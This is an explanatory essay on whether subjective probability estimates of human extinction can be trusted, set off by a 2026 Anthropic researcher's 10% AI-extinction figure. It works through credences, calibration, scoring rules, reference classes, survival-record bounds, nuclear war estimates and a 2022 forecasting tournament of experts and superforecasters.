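# How reliable are subjective probability estimates of speculative, many-step risks to humanity?

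## What does it mean to put a probability on human extinction?

People who study threats to humanity often give percentages for the chance of extinction through nuclear war, asteroid impacts or artificial intelligence (AI), and for the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth. None of these things has ever happened, and most would need a long chain of steps, so nobody can work out the percentages by counting past cases. They are instead subjective probabilities. A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, even something that could only ever happen once.

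The reliability of such numbers became a public question in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (post quoted in full in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He rated the risk from existing models as low. He did not explain how extinction would happen, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

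The Nobel-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. A month earlier, he had told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set beside his own range of 10% to 20%. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denied that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligent AI at all. Newport disagrees about how big the number should be, while Shendruk objects to having a number. Judging Shendruk's objection requires knowing what kind of claim Hubinger was making.

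### Frequencies, models and credences

Some probabilities are frequencies. The odds of dying in a plane crash, one of the risks Shendruk contrasts with AI, come from dividing the number of deaths by the number of flights in more than a century of aviation records. Other probabilities come from models. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has put measurements into physics equations that have been tested many times against past weather. A credence is a person's degree of belief, which they can state without a record or a model.

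The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that practically every probability outside quantum physics rests on somebody's judgement. He allows something close to an objective probability only for things like dice, lottery balls, gas molecules and genetic inheritance. As an example of judgement, he cites a COVID-19 trial in which more than 6,000 hospital patients received standard care, with or without the steroid dexamethasone. The analysis gave a probability of 0.0001 of seeing so large a difference between the ventilated patients in the two groups if the drug did nothing. To calculate this, the analysts assumed that patients' outcomes were independent of one another and that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of survival. Neither assumption was true. The effect was strong enough for this not to matter, but the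 number still depended partly on the analysts' choices.

He draws on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, points out that de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world, and still accepted probability as a degree of belief.

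Hubinger's "I personally think" marks his figure as a credence, and his critics agree that it is one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, describes such figures as subjective credences based mostly on prior opinion and judgement, but grants that credences can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs. Calling the number subjective therefore does not settle whether to trust it. The rain forecast also involves judgement, but it has a long record of tests behind it. Whether a credence can deserve any trust without such a record is a separate question.

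A probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives three cases where the probability of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin you suspect is biased without knowing in which direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. You know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process, but the probability is the same. Someone who says 10% for extinction is claiming that survival is about nine times as likely, and ignorance alone does not produce that opinion. This is a problem for one charitable reading of the September figure, offered in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

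Gold thinks researchers should warn people in words and leave out the number, but words can fail too. In 1961 American military chiefs judged that a planned invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success. Spiegelhalter recounts that in the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance". The Bay of Pigs landing went ahead and failed.

### Coherence

In the 1920s and 1930s, de Finetti and the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey independently used betting to show that credences are constrained, even if they are only opinions. De Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, if you would be equally willing to buy or sell a £1 bet on rain at 30p, your credence in rain is 0.3.

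Suppose a football fan will buy or sell bets that pay £1, at 40p for a home win, 30p for a draw, and 60p for "home win or draw". The last price should be 70p, since the two results exclude each other. An opponent buys the combined bet from the fan for 60p and sells the fan the two separate bets for 70p. If the home side wins or draws, the fan collects £1 on one of the separate bets and pays out £1 on the combined one. If the home side loses, no bet pays. The fan loses 10p either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the theorem that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, and its converse, that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey them. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent.

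Betting on extinction is awkward because no one could collect the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The encyclopedia credits the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach with one solution, which is to define a credence as the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not anyone places it. Under that definition, Hubinger's figure has a definite meaning.

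Coherence is a weak test, though, because it only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster in a desert gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every morning. The two numbers add up to 100%, and no opponent can construct a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss, yet the forecaster will be wrong nearly every day. Similarly, a person can coherently give AI a 90% or a 0.001% chance of killing everyone, provided the rest of their credences fit. Calibration is a separate test of how well probabilities match what happens.

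### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. The events need not resemble each other: an election, a merger and a volcanic eruption can all sit in the 10% group. Spiegelhalter's preferred definition of probability works this way, by collecting similar judgements where the frequency view collects similar events. Here is an invented record of 250 forecasts:

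| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| 70% | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated up to 70% and overconfident at 90%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the last row, because if 50 events each had a true chance of 90%, about 45 would normally occur, give or take two or three.

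A scoring rule grades each forecast with a single number once the outcome is known. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)². The logarithmic score, in its penalty form, is −ln(*p*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. Lower is better on both. For a forecast of 10%, with 1% alongside for comparison:

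| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of that expression in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

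The choice between the two rules matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose events in some group happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who says 10% averages 0.090 on the Brier score, and one who says 1% averages 0.098, which is only 9% worse. On the logarithmic score, the same forecasters average 0.325 and 0.470, so the second does 44% worse. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score but a penalty of 1 on the Brier score.

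A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The second forecaster has a better Brier score, averaging 0.09 against 0.21 for the first. Statisticians call the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones discrimination or resolution. Someone who assigned a 10% risk to every frightening new technology might turn out to be well calibrated over the centuries, but their estimates would not help anyone judge the risk from AI in particular.

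### Why extinction is a hard case

Alexander's defence of credences for one-off events relies on track records. If Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, give a 17% chance to a president's impeachment, he takes the number seriously because things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. He extends the defence to AI and human extinction, though he concedes that people should hold those probabilities less firmly. This extension is harder to defend because extinction lacks nearly everything that made the impeachment forecast checkable.

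Human extinction can happen at most once, so forecasters have no set of cases to count. Their deadlines are often decades away, which leaves them little chance to learn from their errors. A single result would also be very weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%, and 2036 arrives with everyone alive. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

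Scoring also fails for extinction forecasts, because someone must be alive to calculate the scores. If anyone is, the Brier penalty is *p*², which is lowest when the forecast is zero. No one will ever record the 0.81 penalty in the table above. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore say 0% whatever they believed, so the Brier score is no longer a proper scoring rule.

The number of steps is another difficulty. For AI to cause extinction, it would have to reach certain abilities, its makers would have to fail to control it, other safeguards would have to fail too, and everyone would have to die, not just many people. Twenty such yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and a full set of coherent credences has to cover every one. Under the textbook rules, every logical truth must also have probability 1, including those no one has yet proved.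 People are bounded reasoners, with too little time, memory and imagination to list every possibility or work out every consequence of their beliefs. Someone who says "10%" has usually thought through a few scenarios in some detail and made a rough allowance for the rest. The estimate can be too low because there are routes to disaster nobody has imagined, or too high because a vivid scenario is easier to recall than the many dull ways it might not happen.

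### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Before comparing two people's numbers one has to check that they are about the same event, and in September 2026 they often were not. "Doom", in the AI field's slang term "p(doom)", means literal extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or loss of human control to others, as Scribner noted. The figures in circulation that week included these:

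| Speaker | Number | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none stated |

Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems permanently governing a world in which people survive but have no say. Since every extinction is an existential catastrophe, it is incoherent to give extinction the higher probability. "Catastrophe" alone is a broader term. A disaster that killed nine in ten people would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would leave around 800 million survivors, who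 might rebuild. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that "most people could die", which describes a catastrophe, and possibly an existential one, but not extinction.

One person could consistently assign a probability of 3% to extinction, 10% to existential catastrophe and 25% to things going very badly, so we can't tell from the table whether Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. Shendruk conflated these events when she defined p(doom) as the probability of extinction and then listed Amodei at 10–25%, a range that Scribner attached to "a catastrophic outcome".

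It is just as easy to misreport an estimate's deadline or conditions. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, perhaps confusing him with Coxon, who had written of "the end of the decade". Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year. Maxwell's opening sentence attached the phrase "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's post has no such condition. The phrase turns his claim into a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance without safeguards and no chance with them, and who thinks there is a 50% chance of getting them, gives extinction a 5% chance overall.

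## Can a probability be justified when nothing like the event has happened?

People who agree on the event and the deadline still need a basis for their probabilities. In 1662, John Graunt used London's parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with p(doom), since anyone could check Graunt's by repeating the calculation from the same records. There are no such records for AI takeovers, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can produce an estimate that a government should act on.

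### Induction, deduction and judgement

If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to justify a probability is induction from past cases. A car insurer prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Another is deduction from a theory. Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. The third is personal judgement, where the forecaster states a number and asks the sceptic to trust it.

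They argue that induction fails for human extinction caused by AI because nothing similar has happened. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but nobody can infer from these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction fails because nobody has a dependable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the human brain. They also have to guess how much computing the brain does, and their estimates don't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

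They think judgement does not solve this problem. A forecaster's intuition has to draw on past cases or on some idea of how the world works, so it has no basis when both are missing. A forecaster who gives only a number does not have to show that the intuition has such a basis. They also argue that a forecaster cannot rely on a good track record instead, because no feasible record would reveal a habit of exaggerating very rare dangers.

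They accept probabilities for unique events in principle, and say they largely agree with Scott Alexander about that. But they object to governments using these particular numbers to restrict people, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They repeated the three-way argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their later shift towards the medium-term future of AI and their plan to publish a book in 2027.

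### Which past cases count?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting frequency, and no event has a single correct one. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-run questions), gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done that, but a forecaster in 2015 could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him and accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think AI extinction is much closer to unique than anything Tetlock had in mind.

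The estimated chance that AI will wipe out humanity depends heavily on the reference class. If we treat AI as one more powerful technology, we can use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that gives an event a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial after *n* trials without it. Counting 50 major technologies in history, none of which wiped out humanity, gives 1.9%, while counting 5,000 inventions gives 0.02%. If we instead treat AI as the arrival of a more capable competitor, the starting frequency is close to 100%. The Neanderthals and all other human species except ours have disappeared, several of them around the time *Homo sapiens* spread into their regions.

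Alexander runs into the same difficulty in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He writes that most technologies don't destroy the world, which should give a forecaster a low starting figure. But AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so the forecaster has to adjust upwards. That seems right, but the estimate then depends heavily on the size of the adjustment, which no past case determines. Moving from 0.02% to 20%, for example, multiplies the starting figure by a thousand.

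### Where the evidence is better

Asteroids show what a well-grounded extinction estimate needs. Scientists have used thousands of small impacts to measure how frequency falls as energy rises, and they extend that relation to impacts larger than anyone has seen. They check the results against craters and telescope surveys. They then use nuclear test data and physics to estimate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid risk as the exception among extinction risks because it concerns a purely physical system.

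Even so, the physics doesn't cover how people would respond. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has reliable data on whether humanity could deflect a large asteroid.

Plentiful data are much less useful without the physics, as the blogger titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years and found that the chance of an attack killing at least a given number of people fell along a neat line, a pattern called a power law. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The line held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and reaching extinction meant extending it by a further factor of ten million. Its steepness also varied over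 those decades, with an exponent anywhere from 1.5 to 3. Over a factor of ten million, the steeper line ends up about 30 billion times lower than the shallower one.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Estimating the combined risk of human extinction from natural dangers doesn't require a list of causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives its bound from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years.

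Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − μ)^*T*, which for small μ is very nearly *e*^(−μ*T*). A high μ makes a long survival very unlikely. To find the rate that would have left humanity only a 10% chance of lasting this long, set *e*^(−μ*T*) equal to 0.1. Then μ = ln(10)/*T* = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Other rates work out as follows:

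| Annual rate | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 0.01% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Strictly, the 10% in the table is the chance of the survival record given the rate. Turning it into a probability for the rate itself requires an opinion, formed before looking at the record, about which rates are plausible. With a record this long, though, most reasonable opinions lead to similar answers. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and using that record tightens the 1 in 87,000 bound tenfold, to 1 in 870,000.

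Survivorship bias is an obvious worry. Nobody can look back on their own species' extinction, so anyone who checks will find a record of survival. If ten million planets each had a species like ours, with an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, about six of the species would last 200,000 years, and their statisticians would all wrongly conclude that their planet was safe.

The reply is that people on the other planets can count years too. If the risk were that high, around half of those species would reach 10,000 years. Most of those asking the question would then find a short record, provided people could ask it early in their history. In that case, the long human record is evidence of a low rate. The bias becomes serious only if a species has to survive for about 200,000 years before anyone can ask. The 2019 paper models several ways the ability to ask could depend on survival time and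 concludes that the bias is unlikely to invalidate the bounds. It also finds the bounds consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose disappearance would not have stopped humans from counting.

None of this covers dangers that our ancestors never faced, as the paper acknowledges. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Applied to those 81 years, the same formula excludes only rates of nuclear attack above about 2.8% a year, at the same 10% level. Applied to the four years since the release of ChatGPT, it would exclude only rates of AI catastrophe above 44% a year. Even that limit assumes a constant danger, which makes no sense for a technology that changes every few months.

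### Nuclear war

Nuclear war has little historical record, though there have been some near misses. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

Martin Hellman (2008), in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, tried to estimate the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war from this history. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban one, or 6% a year, and gave each a one-in-three chance of leading to such a crisis. He then put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and used the same range for the chance that such use would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a risk of full-scale war of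 between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century.

Only the 6% comes from counting. The rest of the estimate is Hellman's judgement, and historians can read the near misses in opposite ways. If luck prevented war each time, a war would have been likely by now. But the near misses may all have ended peacefully because leaders and officers become very careful when a nuclear war looks possible, in which case they are evidence that deterrence is more reliable than it looks.

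Extinction also requires the war to kill everyone, which depends on climate models that scientists dispute. Xia, Robock and colleagues, in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine as soot blocked the sun. That would still leave billions alive. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The philosopher David Thorstad, in an interview with Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, says that it was effective altruists who showed how hard it is to see nuclear war killing everyone. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its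 members put existential risk first.)

AI takeover doesn't even have near misses that everyone would accept as such. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that Harford describes, tries to copy the asteroid method. Its AI forecasters predict losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. titotal doubts that deaths caused by AI can be extrapolated this way, because there have been too few and they involve current systems, while the people who worry about extinction are worried about future ones.

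AI risk also differs from asteroid risk because AI companies and governments react to forecasts. Any estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI therefore has to include a guess about how people will respond to warnings, including the estimate itself.

### What a number is good for anyway

Alexander first defends such numbers as a way to communicate. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but Andromeda is far less likely, and percentages can express that difference. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports Alexander's estimates as ranging from one in five to one in three, and notes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker means this as mockery, but he could make the comparison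 only because Alexander had given numbers.

Alexander also argues that a person with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something. The second claim is stronger than the first. Someone equally ignorant about three outcomes (AI kills everyone, kills some people, or kills nobody) could just as well give each a third, so the number depends on how they choose to divide the possibilities.

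Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose disagreements and mistakes that words would hide. Suppose someone gives human extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and a crippling AI cyberattack a 1% chance, and says they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These estimates are inconsistent, even though they sound moderate and open-minded. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total extinction risk the person gave. At least one of the three numbers has to change. A second person who gives extinction 10% and already expects the cyberattack would hardly change their estimate if it happened, so the two disagree about an event they could both live to see. Writing down forecasts of such events also lets others hold them to account later.

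These are good reasons to state a credence, but they don't show that anyone else should adopt it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor were asking about. This is partly why the two sides can agree in principle and still disagree about the September figure.

### Does every decision contain a hidden number?

A stronger defence is that refusing to give a probability achieves nothing, because people's choices imply one anyway. Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, but would probably alert the military and wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander infers that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

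In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani quotes this passage and rejects the inference. Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that people learn by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses. In Masrani's version, the president thinks up several actions, discards the silly ones, asks advisers to find fault with the rest, and takes whichever best survives, without multiplying anything. Masrani, who does research on Bayesian statistics, accepts probabilities that real or simulated data constrain. But he objects to the philosopher Toby Ord starting from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one-in-two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines answering, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. He argues that both numbers rest only on someone's assertion and that nobody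 would learn anything from the exchange. He still favours work on the dangers of AI, because his initial decision to do nothing about them did not survive other people's criticism.

Masrani is right that a decision needn't start from a number, but criticism of this kind still seems to rely on likelihoods. An adviser who says that alerting the plantations would achieve nothing is making a claim about what the aliens are likely to want. On the other hand, a single choice implies much less than a precise probability. If an alert costs £10 million and would prevent £10 billion of damage in an attack, a president who weighs only the money and orders the alert reveals a belief that the chance of attack exceeds 0.1%. It could be 0.2% or 90%. Inferring a precise credence would require a great many consistent choices, and nobody makes many choices about human extinction.

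Narayanan and Kapoor also make some probability judgments about unprecedented events. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their own threshold for a techno-optimist near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They defend their position by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a sound political principle, but it can't be used to estimate how large the risk is.

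### Who has to supply the evidence?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on anyone who asserts a high risk, whatever policy they favour. He told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast combines some sensitivity to the truth with random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. For the distant future, he expects very little sensitivity to the truth and a lot of noise and bias, so listeners should almost completely discount the forecast. He often declines to forecast at all because listeners don't discount a professor's forecasts that heavily.

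Thorstad thinks the evidence points to a low risk. Many species last for millions of years. He can name only one mammal that disease has driven extinct, a species of rat on a single island, whereas humans are spread across the planet and can make vaccines. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When pressed, Thorstad said he would go a couple of orders of magnitude lower.

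He also criticises what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People who worry about extinction have examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, found each unlikely to cause it, and moved their concern to future technologies that nobody can examine yet. For example, someone who gives five independent dangers a 2% chance each has a total risk of a little under 10%. If research then rules out four of them, the total should fall to 2%. Keeping it at 10% means raising the estimate for the fifth danger fivefold without learning anything about it. Thorstad grants that this would be legitimate for someone with separate evidence that the total is high, but he doesn't think anyone has such evidence.

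Thorstad's argument is strong against that habit but weaker against people who worried about AI for its own sake from the start. The species record comes from a world without advanced technology, so it has the same gap as the 200,000-year bound. Pierson raised a related objection, that in 1750 moon landings and the eradication of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had hardly any evidence behind them. She granted that there would have been thousands of equally strange falsehoods for each such truth, but suggested that the truths might still be worth searching for. Thorstad replied that they are hard to recognise and that many people mistake a falsehood for one. He mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone unless somebody built a superintelligence in time, and who now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone.

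Thorstad says that when he talks to effective altruists, both sides usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for the disputed claims. He still calls the claims crazy, they still call them plausible, and neither side has any more reasons to offer. They disagree because their prior probabilities, the credences they held before looking at the evidence, differ, and there is too little evidence to bring them closer.

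The critics of September 2026 were more concerned with how a percentage sounds than with priors. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team take it for an expert's estimate. He notes that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that nobody has anything comparable for AI extinction. Shendruk complains that the public is being asked to trust the source instead of the method. The coverage itself provides some evidence of the effect Gold describes. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, wrote that Hubinger "confidently declared" his figure, although Hubinger had introduced it with "I personally think".

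Alexander replies that quoting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate for a global catastrophe is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns what an informed person concluded and whose arguments to read. That works for Bengio, who has published his arguments at length. But Hubinger's post didn't explain how everyone would die, so readers couldn't use it to check the 10%.

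Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject. That is too sweeping, since laboratory researchers learn early what the newest systems can do. But the figure also depends on whether a pathogen could reach every human settlement, and on how armies and governments would behave in the meantime. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of either.

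## What do experts and forecasters say when asked?

Someone who trains language models may know little about pathogens or armies, but a large group can include people who know about each. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works closely with Tetlock, asked a group of specialists and a group of superforecasters the same questions about threats to humanity. Its research director, Ezra Karger, explained why in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Many people had been relying on a table of estimates in Toby Ord's book, which gave one philosopher's opinion on half a dozen fields. Other estimates defined the dangers too differently to compare, so Karger's team spent about six months on definitions.

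### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants also wrote about five million words explaining their reasons.

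Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not be checked in time. For dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and earned better scores for closer predictions.

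The final medians for 2100 were as follows. For AI and nuclear war, the expert column covers only specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
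| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

Experts and forecasters agreed almost exactly about natural causes such as asteroids, where the evidence is best. For AI and nuclear war, the experts' median estimates of extinction risk were seven or eight times the forecasters'. Only 29 specialists answered on AI extinction, and about ten on nuclear questions. Even excluding answers of zero, the 95th percentile estimate of extinction risk was thousands of times the 5th percentile.

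Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Their median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. The gap could arise because medians need not add up even when each person's estimates do, or because some forecasters allowed for dangers nobody has thought of. Some may also have written 1% simply to mean "very unlikely".

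Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave AI extinction a median of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. The top fifth of experts was only five people, and superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. Nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also more likely to be right about 2100.

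The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. AI researchers who don't take extinction seriously have little reason to spend a summer debating it. This selection could have raised the experts' estimates, but nobody can tell by how much without asking the researchers who didn't take part.

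### Four months of argument

AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI started at 6% and ended at 3%, while superforecasters' went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this narrowing, because AI was in the news that summer and participants' forecasts were not independent of one another.

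Some exchanges made no progress. An expert would cite Ord's numbers, a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinion, and they would repeat themselves. Several participants later blamed the format. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. Another thought a comment thread among mostly anonymous teammates was a poor way to examine assumptions and would have preferred calls.

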